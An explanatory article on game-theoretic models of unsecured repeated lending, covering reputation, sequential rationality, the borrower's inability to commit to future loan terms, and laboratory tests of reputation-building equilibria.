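# Repeated lending when the borrower cannot commit to future contracts: sequential rationality and reputation

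## What does a lender rely on when a borrower has only a reputation?

An unsecured loan has no collateral for the lender to seize if the borrower does not repay. Credit-card debt is unsecured, and so is most government debt to foreign bondholders. Courts can make some of these borrowers pay. Where they cannot, the lender needs another reason to expect repayment, and the usual one is that the borrower will want to borrow again. Economists examine this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

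The borrower here takes several loans in turn and cannot promise today which loan he will ask for tomorrow. A lender weighing today's loan must therefore predict tomorrow's, because the borrower would lose that loan by defaulting. The main model of this situation, in Lukyanov's (2023) *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults*, has three dates and two loans.

Borrowers sometimes default by choice. Lukyanov cites an estimate that about 30% of housing delinquencies are strategic, meaning that the household could have paid. In research on household bankruptcy, Fay, Hurst and White found that the financial gain from default explained more of the decision than bad luck did.

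### One loan, then two

Bhaskar and Thomas (2017), in *The Design of Credit Information Systems*, write the one-time loan as a game with two moves. The lender first decides whether to lend. If he refuses, both sides get 0. If he lends and the borrower intends to repay, each side gains 1. If he lends and the borrower intends to default, the lender loses some amount ℓ and the borrower gets 1 + g, where g is the extra he gains by keeping the money. (These are averages, since Bhaskar and Thomas also allow a small chance that the borrower is unable to pay.)

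Both ℓ and g are positive. Once the borrower has the money, defaulting is worth g more to him than repaying. The lender can work this out beforehand, so he refuses to lend. Each gets 0 when each could have had 1. The borrower's sincere wish for the loan doesn't help him, because he will no longer want to repay it when it is due.

Adding a second loan does not by itself give the borrower a reason to repay. If everyone knows which loan is the last, no lender will make it, because the borrower would default. He then has no future credit to protect when the first loan falls due, so he would default on that one too, and no lender will make it either. In Lukyanov's model, a borrower whom lenders know to be self-interested can get only the empty contract, in which he borrows nothing and owes nothing.

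Now suppose the borrower may be one of two types, and only he knows which. An honest borrower never defaults if he is able to repay. Lukyanov models him as suffering infinitely from defaulting but otherwise choosing loans in his own interest. A strategic borrower defaults whenever that leaves him better off than repaying. A borrower's reputation, written π, is the probability lenders assign to his being honest.

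Suppose a borrower owes 40, and a new lender will lend 90 on the same day to anyone who has repaid his debt. A strategic borrower can pay the 40, take the 90 and never repay it, which leaves him 50 ahead. If he defaults, he pays nothing but gets no new loan. So he repays, and the first lender gets his money back whether the borrower is honest or strategic. The new lender knows that a strategic borrower will cheat him, but lends because the borrower may be honest and the terms of the loan allow for the risk.

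The second loan must also be large enough to make repaying the first worthwhile. If the new lender offered only 30, a strategic borrower would lose 10 by repaying first, so he would default.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

Courts and collateral can bind a borrower to repay. Without them, a strategic borrower cannot credibly promise to do so. An honest borrower's dislike of default also binds him to repay, but lenders cannot see it.

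Lukyanov assumes that the borrower cannot commit to a contract before its date arrives, and that the repayment on an earlier loan cannot depend on the size of the next one. This restriction matters even for a borrower who would never default. In the earlier example, nothing obliges an honest borrower to ask for 90 once he has paid his debt of 40. He may prefer to ask for 30. Only an honest borrower would pay 40 to receive 30, so a lender who sees that request can safely lend to him at par, meaning that he owes exactly what he was lent. But if the honest borrower is going to ask for 30, a strategic borrower has no reason to pay the 40. A first lender who counted on repayment from both types has then made a mistake, even though the honest borrower still intends to repay.

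*Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits* (Arce and Villa, 2026) separates a government's promise about how much it will borrow from its promise to repay. In the model, a government borrows in periods 1 and 2, and all the debt falls due in period 3. In the case Arce and Villa call full commitment, the government fixes both amounts of borrowing at the start but still decides in period 3 whether to pay.

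The lenders' own promises also matter. A lender might want to promise to refuse anyone who has defaulted before, or to lend to anyone who has not. Bhaskar and Thomas point out that a lender who deals with each borrower only once cares about the profit on the current loan, so if he expects a borrower to repay, he has no interest in punishing him for what he did to another lender. A lender may also owe the borrower money, and whether he must repay it matters a good deal. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, show that if bankers are free to default on what they owe a government, the government gets lasting benefits from good relations with them, and its reputation can support a large amount of borrowing.

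Of these, the missing promise about future loan terms, or commitment to future contracts, is the one that drives Lukyanov's results on unsecured lending.

### Plans and beliefs

A history is the record of what has happened up to some point in a game. Lenders in Lukyanov's model see the borrower's past and future income, whether he has ever defaulted, and the contract he now proposes. A strategy is a plan that gives a player's action after every history at which he might have to move, including histories that the plan itself would prevent. A borrower's strategy therefore covers what he would do with a debt he never intends to take on.

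A set of strategies forms a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing his own strategy while the others keep theirs. Since lenders do not know the borrower's type, their choices also depend on beliefs, and they revise these by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Write π0 for the borrower's starting reputation and r for the probability that a strategic borrower repays the first loan. An honest borrower repays for certain. After a repayment the reputation becomes

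π1 = π0 / (π0 + (1 − π0) × r).

After a repayment, the borrower's reputation is the probability that he is honest and repays, divided by the probability that he repays at all. If the initial reputation π0 is 0.7 and a strategic borrower repays half the time, repayment raises the reputation to 0.7 / 0.85, or about 0.82. If a strategic borrower never repays, repayment raises it to 1, because only an honest borrower would repay. If a strategic borrower always repays, it stays at 0.7, because both types would have repaid.

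### Threats that a player would carry out

Nash equilibrium has a weakness that matters a great deal for lending. Kreps and Wilson (1982) illustrate it in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* with a monopolist and a firm considering entering his market. In a numerical version of their example, the firm gets 0 and the monopolist gets 2 if the firm stays out. If the firm enters and the monopolist gives way, the firm gains ½ and he gets 0. If it enters and he starts a price war, the firm loses ½ and he loses 1.

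Suppose the monopolist plans to fight any entrant, and the firm stays out because of that plan. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the firm does not want to be fought and the monopolist loses nothing by planning to fight as long as nobody enters. But if the firm did enter, the monopolist would get −1 from fighting and 0 from giving way, so he would give way. The threat therefore deters only a firm that does not think this through. Kreps and Wilson also describe a tough monopolist, who gets 0 from fighting and −1 from giving way. He would carry out the same threat, and a firm that knew his payoffs would be right to stay out.

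Sequential rationality separates these cases. It requires each player's plan to be optimal at every point of the game, given what he believes there, even at points that play never reaches. A lender can therefore refuse a borrower he is sure will default, since the loan would lose money, but he cannot refuse a profitable borrower merely to keep a threat credible. The threat to cut off defaulters therefore has to be examined separately. The same rule applies to promises, so a borrower's announcement that he will ask for 90 next year is not credible if he would prefer to ask for 30 when the year is up.

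An off-path history is one that has probability zero when everyone follows the equilibrium. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows why it matters what players would do after such a history. The first of two players chooses between a safe branch, which gives her 0 and the other player 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the second player can either stop the game, which gives her −1 and him 0, or hand the move back to her. If he hands it back, she chooses between an outcome that gives her 4 and him 5 and one that gives her 5 and him −1.

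She would take the 5. He can see that, so he would stop the game rather than let her move. She can see that he would stop it, so she takes the safe branch and gets 0. She never reaches her final choice, but what she would do there determines the earlier moves. If she could commit at the start to accepting the 4, he would let her move, and she would get 4 instead of 0, while he would get 5 either way. A borrower who cannot commit to his next loan is in much the same position. What he would do later, if left free, rules out an arrangement he would gladly have agreed to at the start.

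This example has no hidden types. Where types are hidden, optimal play depends on beliefs, so the definition of equilibrium has to specify beliefs even at points that nobody expects to reach. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) supplied such a definition. In a sequential equilibrium, each player who has to move has a belief about what has happened so far. These beliefs must be consistent with the strategies, which includes following Bayes' rule wherever it applies. From every point onward, each player's strategy must be the best available given his beliefs and the others' future play.

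The words "wherever it applies" matter because Bayes' rule does not determine what the lender should believe after an event with probability zero. If both types are certain to repay the first loan, a default has probability zero, and the rule would require dividing zero by zero. The sensible belief after a default is that the borrower is not the honest type, because an honest borrower who can pay never defaults. It is harder to choose a belief after an unexpected loan request, since either type could have made it. Kreps and Wilson faced the same problem in their monopolist game, where they admitted that their choice of off-path beliefs was "somewhat arbitrary", though some other choices would have destroyed the equilibrium.

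A deeper worry about this kind of reasoning is that if a player reaches a point that a rational opponent would never have allowed, it is unclear why he should keep predicting that opponent's moves as if he were rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, due to the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that the opponent may have meant to make the rational move and slipped. In lending, another possible explanation is that the lender was wrong about the borrower's type, and the two explanations can call for quite different responses.

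### What a risky loan costs

The gain from these loans comes entirely from the borrower being less patient than the lenders. His discount factor β is the value today of one unit of his consumption at the next date. With β = 0.8, having 100 at the next date is worth 80 to him now. Lukyanov sets the lenders' discount factor at 1, so they value money equally at both dates. If the borrower receives 100 now and repays 100 later, he gains 20 in today's value and the lender loses nothing.

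A loan contract is a pair (b, R), where the borrower receives b now and owes R at the next date. Lenders compete, and an unsecured lender recovers nothing after a default, so he just breaks even when

b = (probability of repayment) × R.

Arce and Villa use another form of the same condition, in which a bond's price equals the probability that the government repays it.

This explains the loan of 90. It is the last loan, so a strategic borrower will default and only an honest one will repay. If the borrower's reputation is 0.9 and he promises 100, the lender expects 90 back and will lend 90. The lender would refuse to lend more, and a borrower who asked for less would receive less than his promise is worth. The difference of 10 is the premium for default risk, and honest borrowers bear it because only they repay the 100.

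An honest borrower will still accept those terms. He receives 90 in exchange for promising a repayment of 100 that is worth 80 to him today, so he gains 10. If his reputation were 0.7, the same promise would bring in only 70 and he would lose 10. His gain on a last loan is (π − β) × R, which is positive only if his reputation π exceeds his discount factor β. A strategic borrower would gladly take the 70, but since an honest borrower would not ask for it, asking would reveal the borrower as strategic.

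This problem also affects the first loan. A strategic borrower would repay a debt of 40 if he expected to be able to borrow 70 at the next date. But honest borrowers would also have to request 70, and at a reputation of 0.7, an honest borrower who has just repaid his debt would prefer a small loan at par, or none. The first lender can work this out before lending.

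## How does a borrower build a reputation when every later step must be optimal?

Suppose the rules fix the size and terms of every loan. The borrower then decides only whether to repay, and lenders need not predict what he will ask for next. If they know he is strategic, lending still unravels from the last loan back. Kreps and Wilson showed how a small doubt about a player's type can prevent this. Their model has a monopolist facing a series of potential rivals, but the reasoning carries over to lending because a monopolist who fights one rival takes a loss now to deter the next, much as a borrower who repays gives up money now to get the next loan.

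### Solving from the last loan back

The borrower meets a new lender in each period, and every lender sees the whole record. A lender who refuses gets 0. A lender who lends gains a if the borrower repays and loses l if he defaults. If the chance of repayment is p, lending is worth p × a − (1 − p) × l, which is at least zero when

p ≥ q, where q = l / (a + l).

A lender who gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 3 if he defaults needs repayment to be at least 75% likely. As in the one-loan game, the borrower gets 0 without a loan, 1 if he repays and 1 + g if he defaults. For now, assume he cares equally about all periods.

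In the last period a strategic borrower defaults, so the chance of repayment equals the borrower's reputation π. The last lender lends only if π is at least q.

In the second-to-last period, a strategic borrower repays for certain if π is already at least q. His reputation stays the same, so the last lender lends to him, and he defaults on that loan.

If π is below q, a strategic borrower randomises in equilibrium, repaying just often enough that a repayment lifts his reputation to exactly q, where the last lender is indifferent between lending and refusing. If the last lender expected strategic borrowers always to repay at this stage, the lender would learn nothing from a repayment and would refuse the last loan, so a strategic borrower would have no reason to repay. If the lender expected them always to default, a repayment would prove the borrower honest and secure the last loan, so a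 strategic borrower would want to repay.

Write P for the overall chance of repayment, counting both types. Bayes' rule turns a reputation of π into π / P after a repayment. Setting this equal to q gives P = π / q. The lender with two periods left needs P to be at least q himself, so he lends only if π is at least q². With three periods left, a repayment has to lift the reputation to q², so P = π / q² and the lender needs π to be at least q³. With k periods left, counting the current one, lending requires

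π ≥ q^k.

This result also has a shorter derivation. Only an honest borrower would repay all k loans, so the chance of k repayments in a row is π. If each lender in turn needs a repayment chance of at least q, then π must be at least q^k. Kreps and Wilson find a threshold of the same form in their market. The entrant with n periods left, including his own, stays out if the chance that the monopolist is tough exceeds b^n, where b is the entrant's profit if the monopolist gives way.

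### Eight loans and a reputation of 0.3

This example has eight periods, with a = 1 and l = 3, so q = 0.75. Counting back from the last period, the thresholds are 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.24, and they keep falling to 0.10 in the first period. The starting reputation is 0.3, and g = 1, so a strategic borrower gets 2 from defaulting and 1 from repaying. The table shows a borrower who has received and repaid every loan so far.

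| Period | Reputation the lender requires | Borrower's reputation | Chance of a loan | Chance that a strategic borrower repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the first three periods both types repay, so lenders learn nothing about which type the borrower is. In period 4 the next lender's threshold is 0.32, slightly above the borrower's reputation, so a strategic borrower starts to default occasionally. From then on, each repayment raises the borrower's reputation exactly to the next threshold.

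The borrower's payoffs determine how often lenders lend in the later periods, just as the lenders' payoffs determine how often a strategic borrower repays. If the borrower defaults, he gets 2 now and nothing afterwards. If he repays, he gets 1 now and can take 2 in the next period if the next lender lends. He is willing to randomise only if these options are worth the same to him, which requires a 50% chance of a loan. The general formula is g / (1 + g). A lender is indifferent between lending and refusing, so he has no reason of his own to lend with a 50% chance, but the equilibrium requires it to keep the borrower willing to randomise.

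Once a lender refuses a borrower, no later lender will accept him, because he can't add to his record without a loan and the threshold rises in the next period. Because of this, an honest borrower has only a one-in-sixteen chance of getting the eighth loan, even though he never defaults. A strategic borrower expects to collect 5 in total, whereas he would collect nothing if lenders knew his type.

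Adding periods at the beginning doesn't change the last five. In an eighty-period game with the same starting reputation, a strategic borrower would repay the first 75 loans with certainty. If the game is long, even a tiny chance that the borrower is honest is enough to sustain lending. In Kreps and Wilson's example, where b is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness keeps entrants out whenever more than ten periods remain. With q at 0.75, a borrower with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest could get credit while at least 25 periods remained.

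Reputation disciplines a strategic borrower only if he is patient enough. With a discount factor of β, the prospect of taking the next loan and defaulting on it is worth β × (1 + g) today. If that is less than g, which here means β is below 0.5, he defaults on the first loan he gets, however many would have followed. Lenders then lend only to borrowers whose reputation is already at least q. Kreps and Wilson find a similar result in their game, where a sufficiently impatient monopolist gives way to the first entrant.

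Lenders need no commitment to refuse loans after a default, since a borrower known to be strategic would not repay any later loan. In Kreps and Wilson's version, however, the tough monopolist is free to give way, and entrants' beliefs can lead it to do so. In one of their examples, two entrants remain and the monopolist is tough with probability 2/3. Even a tough monopolist gives way to the first entrant, because the second would take a fight as evidence of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude this by requiring that fighting never lower a reputation for toughness. This problem does not arise in lending, because an honest borrower by definition never chooses to default.

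Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the observation that a monopolist can deter entry even if every entrant knows it is weak, as long as the entrants are unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a borrower may repay to protect a reputation that no lender privately believes in.

### Lending games in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play an eight-period game of this kind many times. In three sessions, 10% of borrowers had payoffs that made repaying their best choice, and in three others, 33% did. Everyone knew the percentage, but lenders did not know which kind of borrower they faced.

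Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the 33% sessions in francs, the laboratory currency. A lender received 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted, and received 10 for refusing. A strategic borrower received 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 if he got no loan. Compared with refusing, a lender who made a loan stood to gain 30 or lose 110, so q was 110/140, or 0.79. The thresholds, counting back from the last period, were 0.79, 0.62, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.30. With a starting reputation of 0.33, strategic borrowers should always have repaid in the first three periods, about 80% of the time in the fourth, 65% in the fifth, and less often after that. From the fifth period on, a borrower with a clean record should have got a loan 64% of the time.

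Actual play roughly followed this pattern. Defaults became more frequent almost steadily toward the end of the game, and lending was often close to the predicted rate, although some lenders lent to borrowers who had already defaulted. The main discrepancy was that strategic borrowers repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying until later in the game.

Camerer and Weigelt proposed that lenders came to the experiment with a "homemade" prior, a belief that some borrowers with strategic payoffs would repay anyway. The observed behaviour would be rational if lenders put that share at 17%. In the 33% sessions, this belief would raise the starting reputation to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67, or about 0.44. Strategic borrowers would then repay for certain in the fourth period too, and about 85% of the time in the fifth. Nothing would change from the sixth period on, because by then each repayment raises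 the reputation to the same thresholds as it would without the homemade prior.

Choosing an extra belief to fit the data provides little evidence on its own. But the estimate of this "homemade prior" was close to 17% in both sets of sessions, and a prior of about 17% again fit best when Camerer and Weigelt ran new sessions in which no borrower had a financial reason to repay the last loan. That is much better evidence, though Schmidt points out that the method relied on the single period in which defaults first became common and ignored most of the data.

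### When defaulting pays less

Neral and Ochs (1992) tested the theory more stringently in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They first used one of Camerer and Weigelt's sets of payoffs and got much the same results. Then they reduced what a strategic borrower earned by defaulting.

In equilibrium, a smaller reward for default should, oddly, make lenders lend less often, because a smaller chance of future credit is then enough to keep a strategic borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If the reward fell from 150 to 100, for example, the predicted chance of a loan in the later periods would fall from 64% to 44%. The borrower should still repay as often as before, because his repayment rate depends on the lenders' payoffs, which had not changed.

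People responded consistently to the change, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. A homemade prior can't explain this, because it affects when borrowers begin to randomise but doesn't appear in the formula for how often an indifferent lender lends. The failure is a problem for the theory because this prediction is where equilibrium reasoning differs most clearly from common sense. Someone unfamiliar with mixed strategies would probably expect a borrower with less to gain from cheating to be a better risk.

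The two experiments also differed in that Neral and Ochs's game had six periods, the borrower faced the same lender throughout, and the experimenters repaid automatically on behalf of honest borrowers. In theory, having a single lender makes no difference, because a lender who is indifferent at each threshold expects no profit from later loans either. Schmidt suspected that it mattered in practice, because a person who will meet the same borrower again may lend in the hope of starting a good relationship. This could affect a comparison between the two experiments, but it can't explain why behaviour within Neral and Ochs's experiment changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, since the borrower faced a single lender under both sets of payoffs.

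Schmidt also re-estimated the homemade prior from every period of both data sets, allowing for some moves to be random slips. In Camerer and Weigelt's data, where the prior had seemed stable at 17%, his estimate was 19% for the sessions with 10% honest borrowers and 7% for those with 33%. In Neral and Ochs's data, it was 6% at the original payoffs and 30% after the reward for default fell. A belief that people bring from outside the experiment has no obvious reason to grow fivefold because a payoff changed, so the estimated prior probably reflected some other error in the theory.

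Even so, the homemade prior greatly improved the fit. In tests against a more flexible model, Schmidt rejected the equilibrium without a homemade prior in 14 of 15 sessions, but in 11 of them he could not reject the version with one. A model in which people lend and repay at fixed rates, whatever has happened before, fitted much worse than the versions with inflated priors, so the participants were evidently reacting to the record.

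Schmidt's own theory began from a problem in Camerer and Weigelt's data. In equilibrium, every borrower should repay in the first few periods, so a participant who expected equilibrium play would not know how to interpret an early default. Schmidt supposed instead that everyone knows that an intended action sometimes goes wrong, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. One default then doesn't prove that the borrower is strategic. But a strategic borrower can no longer always intend to repay early loans, because if lenders thought that both types always meant to repay, they would treat any default as an accident and keep lending, and he could default without losing future loans. In an example with the payoffs above, lenders believe that about 11% of moves are random, and the borrower starts with a reputation of 0.44. A strategic borrower means to repay the first loan about 93% of the time.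 If he defaults, his reputation falls to about 0.26 instead of zero, and the next lender means to lend 29% of the time. The theory is an appealing explanation of leniency, but it did not describe the sessions better than the homemade prior did.

### Do people count the periods that remain?

The thresholds depend on how many periods are left, so shortening the game should weaken reputation from the first move. Tingley and Walter tested this in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011) by comparing defenders in the monopolist's game who faced four entrants with defenders who faced eight. One defender in three was committed, which meant he earned more by fighting than by giving way. An uncommitted defender earned 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. With four entrants, he should have given way much more often at the start than with eight, and entrants should have challenged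 him sooner.

In Tingley and Walter's experiment, defenders facing four entrants fought just as often early on as those facing eight. Reputation did matter to entrants, who were significantly more likely to challenge a defender if they had seen him back down. But compared with the equilibrium, defenders fought too little against the early entrants and too much against the late ones, and practice closed only part of the gap. Tingley and Walter attribute the rest to people who cared about something other than profit and people who never worked the game out. *An Exploration of Reputation Formation in Experimental Games*, by Brandts and Figueras, reports experiments that varied both the number of rounds and the starting probability of the committed type. According to Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, these experiments and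 Tingley and Walter's both found more cooperation in short games than reputation theory predicts.

Together with Neral and Ochs's result, this is evidence against the formula more than against reputation itself. People give up some of their payoff to protect a good record, and a bad record leaves them worse off. But they don't seem to adjust their behaviour to the number of periods left, or to each other's payoffs, as the thresholds require.

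Cox and colleagues more fundamentally question whether uncertainty about types is what sustains cooperation. In their game, the first player decides whether to trust the second, who can return the trust or exploit it. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, while a first player whose trust is exploited gets 0. In the tenth and last round, trust therefore requires at least a 4/7 probability that the second player is the type who always returns it. After five such games, participants met new opponents, some of whom could see how the second player had behaved in the earlier games. Nobody had known beforehand that this would happen.

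Cooperation rose slightly overall, even though a second player who had cooperated for most of a game and cheated at the end was now exposed as strategic, and by the unravelling argument nobody should have trusted him. Trust increased after good histories and did not fall after bad ones. Cox and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player roughly guesses how long the other will keep cooperating, without asking whether that would be rational for the other player. A player who thinks his opponent is equally likely to stop cooperating in any round does best to cooperate until the round before last.

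Other evidence on how people reason is mixed. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kagel and McGee recorded the discussions of two-person teams playing the game. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier. Kagel and McGee found no sign of anyone trying to pass for an irrational type. Reuben and Suetens, however, let players choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Between a third and two-thirds of the second players who cooperated did so only when the game would continue, which is what a strategic borrower does when he repays to get the next loan.

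Healy (2007) also found behaviour that fits the theory, in a labour market where employers did not know whom they were hiring. He assumed that employers judge workers as a group, so one worker's effort affects what employers expect of the others. Cooperation collapsed in the final period, as the theory predicts, and failed when he made the payoffs unfavourable to it.

Some of the disagreement may come from assuming that lenders calculate. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, proposed a model in which some players only learn from experience, while others look ahead and teach them what to expect. A far-sighted borrower repays because lenders who have been repaid will lend again, whether or not they consider his type. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested a similar model on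 28 sessions of eight-period games, with about 25,000 observations. The model fitted modestly better than an equilibrium model that allowed for mistakes, and both predicted behaviour far better than chance.

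## Which loans survive when the borrower cannot promise the next one?

In the laboratory games, the experimenters fixed the size and terms of every loan. Lukyanov lets the borrower choose them, so each lender also has to predict what the borrower will ask for next.

### The three dates

The borrower has no income at date 0. He receives y1 at date 1 and y2 at date 2, and everyone knows both amounts in advance. His utility is linear, meaning that an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to him however much he already has. If he consumes c0, c1 and c2 at the three dates, the whole path is worth

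c0 + β × c1 + β² × c2

to him at date 0. Economists call the outcome with no lending autarky. He then consumes his income as it arrives, which is worth β × y1 + β² × y2.

At date 0 the borrower proposes a contract (b0, R1) to competing lenders, who accept if they expect to break even. At date 1 he decides whether to repay R1. If he repays, he proposes a second contract (b1, R2) to new lenders. He decides whether to repay before he proposes the new contract, but the repayment and the new loan fall on the same date, so he can use the new loan to help repay the old one. At date 2 he decides whether to repay R2, and the game ends.

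The honest borrower is averse to defaulting even when he cannot avoid it, so he never takes on a debt he will be unable to pay. His second debt R2 can therefore be at most y2, and his first debt R1 at most y1 + b1.

### Why the strategic borrower copies

If the two types proposed different contracts, lenders would know which borrower was strategic, and a borrower known to be strategic gets no credit at either date.

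A strategic borrower can ask for whatever an honest borrower asks for, get the same money on the same terms, and still default. Any contract that an honest borrower wants is therefore worth at least as much to a strategic one. If honest borrowers ask for nothing, a strategic borrower also gets nothing, because any request would reveal that he is strategic.

The same incentive appears in models with quite different details. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a one-time debt market in which a court can seize a defaulter's wealth, but investors cannot see each borrower's wealth. A borrower with little wealth gains by offering the interest rate a wealthier one would. Amador and Phelan (2018), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, describe a government that borrows as a committed government would and reveals its type only by defaulting.

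In Lukyanov's model, lenders learn about a borrower from his repayments but not from the contracts he requests. The honest borrower's preferences determine which contracts both honest and strategic borrowers propose, even though a strategic borrower may get most of the benefit.

### Working back from date 2

At date 2 a strategic borrower keeps his income and pays nothing. The second lender therefore lends b1 = π1 × R2, where π1 is the borrower's reputation after the first repayment. The honest borrower gains (π1 − β) × R2 from this loan, as he would from any last loan, so he wants it only if π1 is at least β.

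A strategic borrower owes R1 at date 1. If he defaults, he consumes y1 now and y2 later. If he repays, takes the second loan, b1, and defaults on that, he consumes y1 − R1 + b1 now and y2 later. Repaying changes his total consumption by b1 − R1, so he repays if the new loan is larger than the old debt, defaults if it is smaller, and is indifferent if they are equal.

His patience does not affect this choice, because he pays R1 and receives b1 on the same date. In the game with fixed loans, the reward for repaying came one period later, so a sufficiently impatient borrower defaulted at once.

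When b1 equals R1, the borrower can roll over his debt, replacing it with a new one of the same size. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, find that exact roll-over also determines how much people can borrow in an economy where defaulters lose access to later loans.

The size of the second loan also determines what a repayment reveals:

| Second loan compared with first debt | What a strategic borrower does at date 1 | Reputation after repayment |
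|---|---|---|
| b1 greater than R1 | Repays | π0 |
| b1 equal to R1 | Either, or randomises | Between π0 and 1 |
| b1 less than R1 | Defaults | 1 |

The central difficulty of the model is that a second loan big enough to make a strategic borrower repay the first also stops repayment from distinguishing him from an honest borrower. The honest borrower can then get the second loan only on terms that reflect his original reputation, and he may not accept them.

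### A safe first loan

A safe first loan is one that both types repay. The lender runs no risk, so the borrower gets it at par, with b0 = R1. Since both types repay, repayment leaves his reputation at π0, and he will want the second loan only if π0 is at least β. The first loan is safe only if the second follows, so it too requires π0 to be at least β.

With β = 0.9, an income of 100 at each of dates 1 and 2, and a starting reputation of 0.85, autarky is worth 90 + 81 = 171. At this reputation, the borrower could raise at most 85 at date 1, by promising all 100 of his date-2 income. The largest first loan that could be safe is therefore (85, 85), followed by (85, 100). A strategic borrower would be indifferent about repaying 85 to receive 85, so we assume he repays.

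An honest borrower who has just repaid 85 must decide whether to ask for the second loan. If he takes it, he consumes 100 at date 1 and nothing at date 2, which is worth 100 to him. If he doesn't, he consumes 15 at date 1 and 100 at date 2, which is worth 15 + 90 = 105. He therefore prefers not to borrow, whatever lenders believe, because he doesn't need their agreement to stay out of debt.

The plan then fails from the beginning. A strategic borrower who expects no second loan will default on the first. The first lender would get 85 back with probability 0.85, an average of 72.25, so he refuses to lend 85 because he would lose 12.75 on average.

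Making the loans smaller would not help. A first debt of 10 is safe only if a second loan of at least 10 follows it. But an honest borrower with a reputation of 0.85 loses 0.05 on every unit he promises to repay at date 2, so he would decline the small second loan just as he declined the large one.

At date 0, the honest borrower might have wanted to commit to taking the second loan to get the first. By date 1 he has consumed the proceeds of the first loan, and taking the second would leave him 5 worse off.

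With a starting reputation of 0.95, the safe loan works. Suppose the borrower takes (90, 90) and then (95, 100). After repaying 90, an honest borrower gets 105 by taking the second loan and 100 by declining it. A strategic borrower gains by paying 90 to receive 95. Both types therefore repay the first lender, and the second lender breaks even because 95% of borrowers pay him 100. At date 0, the two loans are worth 184.5 to an honest borrower, compared with 171 in autarky.

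### A risky first loan

At a reputation of 0.85, the borrower can instead begin with a risky loan, on which a strategic borrower will default. The loan carries a premium, but a borrower who repays it proves that he is honest and can then borrow at par.

Suppose the borrower takes a loan of 85.85 at date 0 and promises to repay 101. The first lender breaks even because he expects to receive 0.85 × 101 = 85.85. If the borrower repays, he can then borrow 100 at date 1 and owe 100 at date 2.

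The first debt is deliberately set at 101, just above 100. An honest borrower can't promise more than his date-2 income of 100, so no lender will advance more than 100 at date 1. A strategic borrower would therefore lose money by repaying 101 to get a second loan, whatever size he expects it to be. The first lender can rule out a later loan request large enough to give the strategic type a reason to repay.

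The table compares each of the borrower's choices with an alternative. Payoffs start at the date of the choice and exclude anything he has already consumed.

| Date and type | Choice in equilibrium | Payoff | Alternative | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, honest | Ask for 85.85, owing 101 | 174.95 | Ask for nothing | 171 |
| 0, strategic | Make the same request | 256.85 | Ask for nothing | 171 |
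| 1, honest | Repay 101 and borrow 100 at par | 99 | Repay 101 and borrow only 1 | 89.1 |
| 1, strategic | Default | 190 | Repay 101 and borrow 100 | 189 |
| 2, honest | Repay 100 | 0 | Default | Infinite loss |
| 2, strategic, if he had borrowed 100 | Default | 100 | Repay 100 | 0 |

The honest borrower owes 101 at date 1 and has an income of 100, so he must borrow at least 1 to repay. He prefers to borrow the full 100, because he gains 0.1 on each unit borrowed at par. The second lender refuses anyone who defaulted but is willing to lend to a borrower who repaid, because only an honest borrower would have done so.

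The last row describes an off-path history, since a strategic borrower never receives the second loan in equilibrium. At date 1, he compares 190 with the 189 he would get by repaying the first loan and defaulting on the second. If he expected to repay the second loan too, repaying the first would be even less attractive.

### Where the two thresholds come from

The honest borrower loses 5.05 on the first of these loans, because he receives 85.85 and gives up a repayment worth 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 to him. The second loan gains him 10 at date 1, which is worth 9 at date 0, so he gains 3.95 overall. He pays about 17.6% interest on the first loan, more than the 11.1% he would accept based on his impatience alone, because repaying it lets him borrow next time at no interest.

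For any risky first loan followed by a loan at par, his gain over autarky is

β × (1 − β) × b1 − (β − π0) × R1.

The first term is the benefit of borrowing at par later. The second is the cost of the first loan when π0 is below β. To keep that cost down he wants R1 to be small, but R1 can't be smaller than b1, or a strategic borrower would repay too. If he brings R1 down to b1, and a strategic borrower still defaults when indifferent, the gain becomes

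(π0 − β²) × b1.

The two loans are therefore worth taking only if π0 is at least β², or 0.81 in the example. At a reputation of 0.80, the promise of 101 would raise only 80.80. The honest borrower would lose 10.10 on the first loan and gain 9 on the second, so he would take neither.

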